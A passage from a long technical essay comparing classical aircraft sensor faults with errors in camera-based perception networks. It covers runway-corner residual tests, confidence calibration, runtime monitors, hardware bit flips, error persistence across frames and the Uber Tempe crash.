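The crew then tried to test the protection that the ice had disabled. In this test, the pilots slow the aircraft until the computers intervene to prevent a stall. Airbus specifies 14,000 feet for the test, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000 feet and waited for the computers to intervene, not knowing that they couldn't. Sensor 3 still worked and triggered the stall warning at about the right angle, but this did not restore the protection. By then the speed was 99 knots. The automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser fully nose-up, and when the captain applied full thrust, the aircraft pitched up out of control. It crashed 62 seconds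 after the first warning. The improvised test, the low altitude and the trim all contributed to the crash, along with the frozen vanes.

The ice also falsified the minimum speeds on the pilots' displays. A simplified lift formula shows how. In steady level flight, the square of the speed multiplied by the angle of attack stays constant, if the angle is measured from the one at which the wing produces no lift. The speed at which the aircraft will reach its limiting angle is therefore

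limit speed = present speed × √(present angle / limiting angle)

Suppose the limiting angle is 16 degrees and the aircraft flies at 4 degrees at 200 knots. The limit speed is then 100 knots. When the aircraft slows to 120 knots, the true angle rises to 11.1 degrees and the formula still gives 100. If the vane is stuck at 4 degrees, the formula gives 60. The pilots would see a margin of 60 knots when they had only 20. The BEA found that the displayed limits were too low and fell in proportion to the airspeed, as in this example.

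The crew did not notice the one clue on board, a message on a display telling them to check the weight. It appeared because the A320 calculates its weight in two ways, from the angle of attack and from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned, and the two results no longer agreed.

A similar freeze affected a Lufthansa A321 climbing out of Bilbao in 2014. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, found that sensor 1 had stuck at 4.2 degrees, the same reading as one of the vanes off Perpignan. This time the frozen angle was too high, so the protection pushed the nose down, whereas off Perpignan it had been too low for slow flight and the protection had not activated. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the aircraft descended for about a minute, and the flight control computer then rejected the data from the one vane that had not frozen, because it differed from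 the other two. The commander could fly level only by holding the sidestick two-thirds of the way back. The crew regained normal handling by switching off a second unit, which disabled the protection, and landed safely in Munich, as the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* records.

According to the ATSB, Airbus's safety assessments for the A320 and later the A330 both considered the possibility of two vanes with similar wrong readings outvoting the correct one. The A330 assessment put the probability below one in a billion per flight hour, based on failure analyses of the units, which probably did not cover water from a hose. By then, a French safety directive, DGAC's *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), had already ordered inspections or modifications on the A320 because of a shared fault. Unlike the Qantas spikes, the frozen vanes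 were included in the designers' analysis, but with a probability that now looks too low.

The fix for frozen vanes was simple to describe but took years. EASA's emergency directive *Airplane Flight Manual* (2012) followed a flight on which all of an A330's angle-of-attack sensors became blocked during the climb. For the A320 family, the US Department of Transportation lists successive orders, first to replace the sensors' cone-shaped plates with flat ones, then to give pilots an emergency procedure, and then to replace certain sensors and test their heating. EASA eventually let airlines drop the emergency procedure for particular combinations of sensor and flight control computer.

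Software may now also catch the fault. In a pilots' forum thread started by Rocket3837 (2023), another member says that newer A320 computers compare each vane's reading with the load factor, which is lift divided by weight. This is weak evidence for what Airbus installed, but the check makes sense. In the example above, a wing at 4 degrees would support only 36 per cent of the aircraft's weight at 120 knots. Accelerometers would show that the wing was supporting the full weight, so the computer could reject both frozen vanes even though they agreed.

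### What remains of the contrast

Off Perpignan, two angle-of-attack sensors gave the same false but normal-looking readings, and did so only because a careless wash was followed by the cold of cruise altitude. Maintenance staff tested the Qantas unit after it failed in 2006 and found no further problems, but it failed again two years later. A network with a blind spot would also pass inspection. Errors that are plausible, shared or dependent on conditions therefore can't justify rejecting perception networks unless they also justify rejecting angle-of-attack sensors.

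A better argument for the contrast is that engineers could fix these faults with rules that other people can check. A supervisor can see whether a sensor is covered before a wash. An engineer can read the rule that rejects an oscillating vane, replay the Qantas spikes through it, and work out which other patterns it would catch. A developer whose network misses white aircraft on snow can retrain it with more pictures of them, but can't write down which scenes the new weights will handle.

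One weakness in the argument is that the causes look few partly because investigators know only about those that led to noticeable trouble. The A330's flaw went undetected for 16 years, and when Airbus reviewed the logic for other measurements after the accident, it found further, less serious weaknesses. Rarity distinguishes sensor faults from perception errors more firmly than simplicity does. There were three cases in 128 million hours, and no perception network has come close to demonstrating a rate that low.

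Investigators traced the Perpignan ice to a particular Monday's rinse, but they never found out what went wrong inside the Qantas unit. The ATSB judged a software bug, vibration, temperature and electromagnetic interference all unlikely, and could not determine whether a high-energy particle had hit a chip. Airbus instead changed the software that received the unit's data. Supporters of the untrusted-sensor view can reasonably cite this as a precedent, because the change made the aircraft safe against a failure nobody could explain. But the precedent depends on the spikes having had a recognisable pattern and on the other two units still working.

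Developers can also write rules for networks, such as Li and colleagues' limits on sun angle and brightness for a landing camera. Such a rule restricts where the network may operate without changing its weights, just as an instruction to cover a sensor during washing doesn't improve the sensor. But the instruction covers its cause better, because a covered sensor is protected from the water of any hose, while a limit on sun angle protects only against the glare that the developers happened to test.

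Classical faults are not always purely physical. In October 2025, a JetBlue A320 cruising at 35,000 feet pitched down for four or five seconds and lost about 100 feet, according to SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes Airbus as saying that one type of flight control computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running a particular software version. EASA states that a software update had introduced the weakness. The trigger was physical, but every computer of that type that received the update had the weakness, and Airbus's remedy was to replace that software version with another.

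## Whether anything on board reveals a wrong output

Off Perpignan, the only clue that the vanes had frozen was a disagreement between two calculations of the aircraft's weight. A camera landing system can make a similar check by comparing the runway corners its network finds with the runway's published dimensions. Designers can also look for warning signs in the network's confidence, the image, or the numbers inside the network.

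### Fitting a runway to its corners

A satellite navigation receiver needs signals from four satellites to work out its position and the error of its own clock. With a fifth signal it has one measurement to spare, so if one satellite transmits a wrong time, usually no position fits all five. This test is RAIM, short for receiver autonomous integrity monitoring. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, by researchers at Stanford University and Airbus, adapts it to runway images:

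1. The network takes a crop of the camera image, 224 pixels square, and outputs a position for each of the runway's four corners. It also outputs a standard deviation for each coordinate, as an estimate of its own error.
2. Ordinary software finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four corners, giving less weight to the uncertain ones.
3. The software calculates where the corners would appear from there. The residuals are the differences between these points and the network's.
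4. It divides each residual by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up.
5. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image.

To choose the threshold, a designer needs to know how large the sum gets when nothing is wrong. If the network's errors are normally distributed and as large as its standard deviations imply, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution. Four corners give eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and attitude take up six of them, so two are left over. With two to spare, the chance that a good image gives a sum above s is

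e^(−s/2)

A threshold of 27.6 gives one false alarm in a million images, or about one every 11 hours at 25 images a second. If every standard deviation is 1 pixel, a combined residual above about 5.3 pixels triggers the alarm.

The researchers used 10,093 training images and 1,261 validation images from LARD, the public runway dataset that Dario and colleagues also used. Three versions of the network had average errors of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 pixels. With the 0.8-pixel version, the sums for the validation images closely matched the theoretical curve.

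The researchers then simulated an error in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres from its true position. They added this error to all the validation cases and recalculated the sums, which were clearly separate from the sums for the unaltered cases. No plausible aircraft position fits a correct near end and a misplaced far end, so the test can catch a large, confident error without access to the right answer. But the researchers added this error themselves, at the same size each time, and they say further studies on real-world images are necessary.

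The test also relies on the network's standard deviations, which were slightly too small even on the validation images. The researchers suggest enlarging them by about 20 per cent, which divides each sum by 1.44. Without this correction, if the true errors were 20 per cent larger than predicted, a threshold of 27.6 would produce about 70 false alarms per million images instead of one. Standard deviations that are too large reduce false alarms but make the test miss more real errors.

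### Errors that leave no residual

The RAIM test has a limit that follows from its geometry. When the aircraft moves slightly, the corners shift in the image by a proportional amount:

y = Hx + e

Here x contains six numbers, for small movements in three directions and small rotations about three axes. The eight numbers in y are the resulting shifts in the corner coordinates that the network reports, the matrix H converts movements into shifts, and e is the network's error. If all the standard deviations are equal, the best fit is x̂ = H⁺y, where H⁺ is the matrix that gives the least-squares solution. (Unequal standard deviations add weights to the formula but don't change the conclusion.) The residual is

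r = y − Hx̂ = (I − HH⁺)(Hx + e) = (I − HH⁺)e

because HH⁺H = H. The true position has dropped out, and only the error matters. Now suppose that the error has the form e = Hδ, where δ is some movement of the aircraft. Then

r = (I − HH⁺)Hδ = 0, and x̂ = x + δ

The network has put the corners exactly where they would appear from another position. The software calculates that position and finds a perfect fit.

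Errors in eight coordinates have eight independent components. Six of these are indistinguishable from a movement of the aircraft, so the test can detect only the other two. If the errors in the coordinates are independent and equally large, a quarter of the total squared error appears in the residual on average.

Suppose a camera with a focal length of 3,000 pixels points horizontally along the centreline of a runway 45 metres wide and 3,000 metres long. The table shows where the runway's corners appear in the image from two camera positions.

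| Corner position in the image | 1,500 m from the runway, 90 m high | 1,600 m from the runway, 96 m high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near corners, either side of centre | 45.0 pixels | 42.2 pixels |
| Near corners, below the horizon | 180.0 pixels | 180.0 pixels |
| Far corners, either side of centre | 15.0 pixels | 14.7 pixels |
| Far corners, below the horizon | 60.0 pixels | 62.6 pixels |

If the aircraft is at the first position and the network reports the corners as they would appear from the second, no corner is off by more than 3 pixels. The calculated position is 100 metres too far back and 6 metres too high, but the residual is zero.

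The researchers acknowledge that their test gets worse as the errors of the corners become more correlated, and that it cannot detect a fault if they are perfectly correlated. This is a bigger problem for a camera than for a satellite receiver. Each satellite has its own clock, so a fault in one usually doesn't affect the others, whereas all four corners are estimated from the same image by the same network.

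A network could make such an error at an airport with parallel runways. Such airports supplied about 64 per cent of the images in a newer version of the dataset, according to Valentin and colleagues, who had to paint a coloured square on these images to tell the network which runway to find. If a network picked the wrong one of two identical runways, the four corners it found would still form a perfect runway. The residual would therefore be close to zero, even though the calculated position would be wrong by the distance between the runways.

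An independent measurement would reveal many of these errors. In the example above, a radio altimeter accurate to 1 metre would contradict the calculated height. It would add a ninth measurement without adding an unknown, so an error would go unnoticed only if it looked like a movement at constant height. Satellite navigation could also reveal that the aircraft had lined up with the wrong runway. But an instrument can't reveal errors smaller than its own, so a satellite position that may be off by 10 metres can't reveal a camera error of 5 metres.

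The residual test also needs an object whose shape and position are known in advance, which a truck on the runway is not. If the network misses the truck, the software has no truck corners to fit, and the runway's corners are still consistent with each other. Checking each frame against a prediction can also fail to reveal the missed truck, because a truck that was never in the model is not in the prediction either.

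### What a confidence score can reveal

A low confidence score can warn that a detection is wrong only if the detector's scores are calibrated. For example, about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites findings that neural object detectors are poorly calibrated even on images like those they trained on.

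Engineers can often repair miscalibrated confidence scores by recalibration, which means comparing the scores with results on labelled images and fitting a correction. If detections with a score of 0.9 are right 70 per cent of the time, the software replaces 0.9 with 0.7. The correction is only valid for images like the ones used to fit it. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that calibration often breaks when a detector moves to a new setting. The detector can then give high scores to wrong detections or low scores to right ones, and the problem can differ between kinds of object and parts of the image.

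Recalibration also doesn't make the detector better at detecting objects. In one experiment described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), recalibration improved a detector's scores on foggy street scenes, but fog still made its boxes less accurate. In another, researchers trained a detector on one collection of driving images and tested it on a different one. Most of its errors were missed objects.

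The main weakness of confidence as a warning is that a missed object has no score. A pilot who wants to land needs the probability that the runway is empty, which standard detectors don't output. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tried to derive it from the confidence scores of two common detectors. For regions of one size, the average gap between the calculated probability and how often the regions were really empty was 0.99, where 1 is the worst possible. One form of recalibration reduced the gap to 0.002, but results for regions of other sizes were about as bad as before.

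Suppose a method gives each pixel a 99.9 per cent chance of being empty and treats the pixels as independent. The chance it gives a whole region of being empty then falls as the region grows, from 37 per cent for 1,000 pixels to 0.005 per cent for 10,000. A correction that fixes the figure for the smaller region will not fix it for the larger one.

When a detector misses an object, it may still have produced a low-scoring candidate for it. Detectors usually generate many weak candidates and discard those below a threshold, so a truck that scored 0.3 is discarded if the threshold is 0.5. A monitor could check the discarded candidates too. It would recover some missed trucks but also report more that don't exist, and it wouldn't help where the network had produced no candidate.

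Even when a network's confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, some high-scoring detections are wrong. If it makes 100,000 detections with a score of 0.999, about 100 of them are wrong, and they have the same score as the correct ones. To support a claim of one error in a billion, the scores would have to be accurate to nine decimal places, and nobody could check that without billions of labelled examples.

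### Three monitors on a runway detector

Other monitors check for conditions in which the network is likely to be wrong. Dario and colleagues built one for each of their three kinds of data threat and tested them on a network that draws a box around the runway. They trained the network on 6,410 images of 22 runways.

The first monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the operational design domain by comparing its position and attitude with the limits for a normal approach. In service, the position and attitude would come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors. The second monitor measures each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) before the image reaches the network. It rejects the image if any of these measurements would be extreme among the training images. The third monitor checks values in the network's last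 layer before the output. During development, software groups the values from correct detections into clusters and finds the smallest range that encloses each cluster. In service, the monitor rejects a detection whose values fall outside all these ranges.

The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen before. Dario and colleagues counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one, or drew a box that overlapped the true one by less than 70 per cent (measured as the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together). By this strict standard, the network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images. With all three monitors running, undetected errors fell to 10.5 per cent of the images, but the monitors also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 per cent of the images.

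The following table shows their results as shares of the wrong outputs and of the right outputs. The last column gives the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Right outputs rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating domain | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Input image | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Network's last layer | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
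| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

The three monitors together rejected half the errors, but the last column shows that an image that passed all three was still wrong 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 20.2 per cent without any monitor. The input monitor did hardly better than chance. It rejected almost exactly a fifth of the wrong outputs and a fifth of the correct ones, as it would have done by rejecting a fifth of the images at random. Only the monitor on the network's last layer rejected a clearly larger share of wrong outputs than of correct ones.

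These were deliberately simple monitors on a small network, and more elaborate ones may do better. The operating-domain monitor also stops the crew from relying on the system in conditions it was not designed for. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for use in a safety-critical system.

### Noise, blur and fog

The input monitor seemed to perform much better in a second experiment, in which Dario and colleagues degraded the images in five ways, each at three levels. Under the heaviest random noise, the network was wrong on 81.6 per cent of the images, and the input monitor caught all of these errors by rejecting every image, including those the network got right. It also rejected every image at the highest levels of brightness and defocus blur.

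Rejecting everything is sensible when a camera produces mostly noise. In this case the monitor works like a classical sensor check. Heavy noise is a classical fault that changes the whole image, and a few simple measurements can detect it. The errors on ordinary images came with no such detectable change.

Medium frosted blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, was harder to catch. It nearly doubled the network's error rate to 38.6 per cent, but the input monitor rejected less than a sixth of these errors, apparently because the blur hardly changed the four properties the monitor measured. The monitor rejected nearly all of the images with heavy fog, although the network was still right on about 71 per cent of them.

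The last-layer monitor, which had been the most selective on ordinary images, caught only about 6 per cent of the errors under the heaviest noise. It uses numbers calculated by the network, so whatever disrupts the network's calculations can also disrupt the monitor. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend filtering out unusual images first and using the last-layer monitor on the rest.

### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

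An input monitor relies on the assumption that a network does well on images like its training data and badly on others. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that this confuses images that resemble the training data with images the network gets right. A monitor that looks for unfamiliar images can therefore reject correct outputs on unfamiliar images and miss errors on familiar ones.

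It is also hard to say when an input becomes unfamiliar. Guérin and colleagues brightened small photographs in steps and tested a network on them. Its accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on the original photographs to 80.4 per cent, then 55.2, then 37.9, with no obvious step at which the photographs became unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every photograph at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

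To find out how much a better monitor could help, researchers simulated a perfect one, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every familiar one. They tested it with two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed kinds of object that the network had no label for, so its answer was bound to be wrong. Even on these sets, the monitor typically missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors, because the network also got some familiar images wrong. On sets of images that were degraded or altered to fool the network, the monitor missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers.

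The figure of 7 per cent depends on how many unfamiliar images are in the test, and it could be far higher in service. Suppose a network is wrong on 63 of every 1,000 familiar images. If the test adds 1,000 images of unknown objects, there are 1,063 errors, and the perfect monitor misses only the 63, or 6 per cent. If a camera in service records 10 unknown objects for every 1,000 familiar images, there are 73 errors and the monitor misses 63, or 86 per cent. An airliner that flies the same routes every week mostly encounters familiar scenes, so most of its errors could well be ones this monitor cannot catch.

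Guérin and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how many wrong outputs they reject, rather than how many unfamiliar images. When they compared six existing monitors by both standards, the rankings differed, so the choice of standard affects which monitor looks best. Developers usually tune a monitor on all the training images, including a few that the network gets wrong, which teaches the monitor to accept those errors. They found that leaving those images out raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent, with almost no extra false alarms.

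If a network fails to detect white aircraft on snow, either kind of monitor could miss the error. A snowy airport in good light may have normal brightness, edges and colours, and the image will resemble the training data if that data included many such airports. The aircraft occupies a few hundred pixels, and a monitor would need to recognise it there to detect that the network had missed it.

### A check on what the network has recognised

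Valentin and colleagues tried a more specific check on a network's internal activity, using the 512 recurring patterns they had found there. Their monitor rejects an image unless enough of the patterns that indicate a runway are active. An active pattern can only make the monitor more likely to accept the image, and if none is active, the monitor rejects the image by default.

The monitor needed only 34 of the 512 patterns to separate images that contained the runway from images that did not, with an AUC of 0.96 (guessing gives 0.5). Valentin and colleagues had classed about 78 per cent of the selected patterns as content, such as runway edges, and the rest as style. When the monitor rejects an image, an engineer can therefore see which expected features were absent, which is more informative than a single score for how unusual the image is.

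However, the test was easier than detecting errors during a landing. For the bad examples, Valentin and colleagues cropped each picture so that all four runway corners lay outside it, which meant no network could have located them. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect whether a runway is in view, but it provides little evidence about whether the monitor can detect that a predicted corner is in the wrong place.

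For position errors, the second ability matters more. On the test images, the network's median error was 1.9 pixels but its mean error was 4.4, so a minority of images had much larger errors. Valentin and colleagues attribute these mainly to runways heavily obscured or partly out of the frame. Some of these images may lack the expected patterns, and the monitor could help with those. But the network can also pick the wrong corner, such as one on a parallel runway, when the image shows clear edges and markings.

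The RAIM test and this monitor could each catch some errors that the other misses. If the network outputs four consistent corners for a picture of a forest, the residual is zero, but the runway patterns should be missing. If it recognises the runway but misplaces one corner, the patterns are present, but the residual may be large. Both would miss an error in a clear picture of a runway if the wrong corners were consistent with another position.

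### Broken hardware and ordinary mistakes

The same network can also go wrong because of a fault in its computer. Cosmic radiation or an electrical leak can flip a bit in memory, changing one of the network's weights or intermediate values. These errors are usually easier to detect than a network's ordinary mistakes because of how computers store numbers.

A common format uses 32 bits per number. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (the number's rough size), and the other 23 give its digits. Flipping one of the digit bits changes the number slightly and usually has no effect on the output. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, so a weight of 0.01 becomes a number with 37 digits.

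A range limit can catch an error caused by flipped bits in a neural network, just as it catches a vane reading at the end of its scale. In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) recorded the largest values that normally occur at various points inside three image classifiers, used these as limits, and then flipped random bits. Between 1 and 3 per cent of the flips changed a correct answer into a wrong one, and the limits caught about 99 per cent or more of these.

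The limits would not catch ordinary mistakes, because a network can produce a wrong output while all its internal values are of normal size. When Geissler and colleagues ran the test without injecting faults, they confirmed that no value exceeded its limit. Classifiers of this type get a fifth or more of such images wrong in normal operation, so the check must have missed those errors.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to degraded images in *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*. They found that a memory fault typically changes a few internal values by a huge amount, while noise or blur changes many values slightly. A small decision tree using two to four statistics could recognise both. For one object detector, it needed data from only two of 75 layers. With all the statistics available, at least 96 per cent of its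 alarms were justified, and it caught at least 98 per cent of the harmful faults.

These figures count an output as an error only if it is worse than the same network's output on the clean image with fault-free memory. If a detector misses a pedestrian in the clean image, that miss is part of the baseline, and the monitor learns to treat the internal values behind it as normal. The high scores therefore apply only to errors caused by damage to the image or the computer, not to errors the network makes when both are intact.

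Errors caused by bit flips also produce different outputs from a network's ordinary errors. Laskar, Rahman and colleagues compared the two in 30 image classifiers in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*. They called an error safety-critical if it would probably make a self-driving car react wrongly. Mistaking a bus for an albatross counts, but mistaking it for a cab doesn't, because the car brakes for both buses and cabs. Ordinary errors mostly confused similar things, such as a baby and a girl, while bit flips more often produced absurd results, such as a man labelled as a mushroom. The share of errors that were safety-critical was 2.3 times as high for bit flips as for ordinary errors on one large set of photographs, and 4.1 times as high on another.

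An absurd label is more dangerous if the car acts on it, but other software can detect it more easily. A rule that flags any large vehicle relabeled as a bird between frames would catch the "albatross" label but not the "cab" label.

Laskar and colleagues reasonably conclude that networks probably need protection from hardware faults even though they also make ordinary errors, but the ordinary errors appear to be the larger problem in their data. On the set with the ratio of 4.1, the classifiers were wrong on about 25 per cent of the images, and roughly 6 per cent of those errors were safety-critical, or about 1.6 per cent of all images. A bit flip changed the answer about 2 per cent of the time, and 26 per cent of those changes were safety-critical, or about 0.5 per cent of all flips. Bit flips are rare, but even if one occurred during every image, dangerous ordinary errors would be about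 three times as common as dangerous errors caused by bit flips.

Hardware faults are not always obvious, though. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) flipped single bits in several object detectors. In YOLOv3, tested on a standard collection of everyday photographs, a harmful flip in a calculated value added an average of 333 false boxes to an image, and average confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.99. A simple limit on the number of objects would catch this. In Faster R-CNN, harmful flips removed a quarter to a third of the correctly detected objects, but they added no false boxes and hardly changed the confidence in the remaining detections, so the result looks like an ordinary miss from outside.

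A lasting fault can also produce phantom objects that persist from frame to frame, as real objects do. In tests where Qutub and colleagues held one bit of YOLOv3 at 1 throughout a video, 2 to 3 per cent of the faults had this effect. When the stuck bit was the highest exponent bit of a weight, 96 per cent did, and the phantoms covered more than 80 per cent of the image on average.

Engineers can detect hardware faults that cause no obvious failure, such as a flipped bit, by running the same image through a second computer with the same weights. A flipped bit in one computer will probably make the outputs differ, but an ordinary mistake by the network will appear in both outputs, so comparing them won't reveal it.

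## Whether errors average out over time

A network that processes 25 camera frames a second has 1,500 chances to locate the runway during a one-minute approach. Engineers have long used repeated samples to clean up noisy sensor data, for example with Kalman filters and persistence counters. These methods work if errors in successive samples are unrelated, or if the sensor produces bad samples only briefly.

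Suppose a network's estimate of an aircraft's sideways position has a typical error (one standard deviation) of 2 metres. If the errors are independent, the average of n frames, corrected for the aircraft's motion, has a typical error of 2/√n metres. For 1,500 frames that is 5 centimetres. But the view changes slowly during an approach, so the errors may change slowly too. If the correlation between frames fades with a time constant of τ seconds, then T seconds of frames are worth only about

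T / 2τ

independent ones. With τ = 5 seconds, the whole approach is worth six independent frames, and the average is typically off by about 0.8 metres. A filter designed for independent noise would still report an uncertainty of 5 centimetres. If the error stays the same throughout the approach, averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

### Thirty frames of one object

The same problem affects missed objects. Suppose a camera records 30 frames of every object it passes. The network misses one object in 200 in every frame, perhaps because of its colour. It misses each of the others in 0.5 per cent of frames, at random. The miss rate per frame is

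0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 = 0.009975

or about 1 per cent. A developer who knew only this rate, and assumed independence, would put the chance of missing an object in all 30 frames at 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰. The true chance is one in 200. With 300 frames per object it would still be one in 200, while the developer's figure would fall to 10⁻⁶⁰⁰.

The developer could discover the mistake by counting how often one miss follows another. If errors were independent, the network would miss an object 1 per cent of the time after missing it in the previous frame. In this example, it misses the same object in two successive frames with probability 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005², or 0.005025. Dividing this by 0.009975, the probability of a miss in a single frame, shows that a second miss follows the first about 50 per cent of the time. The count requires recordings in which someone has marked the true objects, so the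 test can be run during development but not in flight.

Whether errors persist depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety case for perception in automated driving, gives two examples of position errors. A designer can treat successive errors caused by rain as independent, but errors caused by the reflective surface of an oncoming car will recur in every frame.

### How long real misses last

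A perception system usually passes its detections to a tracker, software that links them from frame to frame into a path for each object. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, point out that trackers typically assume errors are random and independent, but that learned detectors tend to repeat an error when the input is similar. The assumption is still in use. For example, *PreSIST* (2026), which predicts how long objects will stay where a robot last saw them, builds on a filter with a fixed probability of missing an object that is still there.

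In one recording from KITTI, a public driving dataset, a detector followed a distant car for some time, lost it for three frames and then found it again. Motro and Ghosh think the likely causes were distance and black surfaces that absorb laser light. If a tracker assumes an independent 5 per cent chance of a miss in each frame, three misses reduce the probability that the car exists from 99.9 to 11 per cent. Motro and Ghosh gave each object a hidden property, "detectable", that tends to stay the same from one frame to the next. With this change, the probability after three misses was 87.5 per cent.

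False detections can persist too. In another recording, the detector classified a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles together as a vehicle in frame after frame, with a confidence of only about 0.15. Motro and Ghosh calculate that a tracker treating four such detections as independent evidence could assign a 99.8 per cent probability to the nonexistent vehicle.

Tests of these changes with three detectors used a standard score that subtracts missed objects, false detections and confused identities from a maximum of 100. Allowing for persistent misses raised the score by 0.2 to 1.3 points, while allowing for persistent false detections raised it by 5 to 14. False detections were easier to handle because the tracker could follow them, and a false vehicle usually stays still and disappears when the angle of view changes. A car that the detector never finds gives the tracker no path to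 extend.

Newer measurements show that errors vary widely in duration. *Benchmarking SAM2-based Trackers on FMOX* (2025) tested video trackers on fast-moving objects. In one short failure, all of them lost a falling rubber in a badly blurred frame, and one failed to find it for three more frames. *Following the Flow* (2026), a study of small objects filmed with event cameras, found that the older methods it tested often detected an object in short bursts, with frequent periods of few detections between them.

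Gaps of a second or more also occur. In *Beyond Leaderboard Scores*, Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados (2026) gave seven trackers the same lidar detections, recorded by a robot moving among pedestrians on a university campus. They examined gaps in which the detector lost a pedestrian after following them for at least half a second, then later found them again. One second into a gap, the best tracker still had a roughly correct position under the same identity in 45.4 per cent of cases. The second best did so in 37.0 per cent and the other five in less than 1 per cent, partly because many trackers stop reporting an object soon after its detections stop. A tracker given the pedestrians' true identities and movements reached 86.8 per cent.

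Some of those gaps probably occurred because people walked in front of one another, which is not a mistake by the network. The selection also leaves out pedestrians the detector never found, so the test can't measure how common the one-in-200 case is.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) give indirect evidence that misses persist on roads. They ran a lidar detector on 6,019 nuScenes test frames, recorded half a second apart. In 15.25 per cent of the frames, the detector missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car, or placed one more than 3 metres from its true position. They then trained a monitor to recognise such frames from the detector's internal activity. The monitor predicted errors 1.5 seconds ahead (AUC 0.687) almost as well as it recognised them in the current frame (AUC 0.692, where guessing gives 0.5).

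The detector's present activity helps predict a miss 1.5 seconds later, which it couldn't do if misses were purely random. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that persistent errors may be part of the explanation. But a crowded street also stays crowded for several seconds, and the labels apply to whole frames, so the result doesn't show that the detector kept missing the same car.

### Errors that keep changing

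Some learned errors change from frame to frame, and these can also do harm. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, addresses "detector flicker", in which a detector misses an object for a single frame. An ordinary tracker may delete the object at once. When the detector finds it again, the tracker treats it as new and waits for several detections before reporting it, so a one-frame miss leaves the object unreported for several frames.

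*Albireo* keeps an object that was recently detected with confidence for up to two missed frames. In its pilot tests, waiting five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen. No single waiting time therefore suits every error, since a short wait turns brief misses into longer ones and a long wait preserves objects that have moved or left.

The best-documented harm from changing errors is a fatal crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 72 kilometres per hour under computer control, with one operator on board. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, found that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash. This is how it labelled her and predicted her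 path:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, like all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
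| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the label changed, the software did not use her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. When the label stayed "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to build up a new position history, the software predicted that she would travel along her lane, although she was walking across it. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

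### The label and the logic

Assuming that the classifier was a trained network, as such classifiers usually are, the wrong labels were its error. The label changed during the 5.6 seconds but was never "pedestrian", so a vote over all the labels would not have corrected the error.

Conventional software could have detected the danger without labelling the pedestrian correctly. If each measured position was off by 0.2 metres, two positions taken a second apart would give her speed to within about 0.3 metres per second. A person walks at roughly 1.4 metres per second, so the software would have detected that something was crossing the road.

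Uber's car also had time to stop. The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within these limits, a car at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop. Uber's car was 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash, when the software was predicting that a vehicle would continue along the next lane.

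Other conventional rules made things worse. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm. This delay acted as a persistence counter and used up most of the remaining time. The software then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had programmed it not to brake hard when hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. The operator, whose job was to intervene, had been streaming a television show on a phone and was looking down until about a second before the impact.

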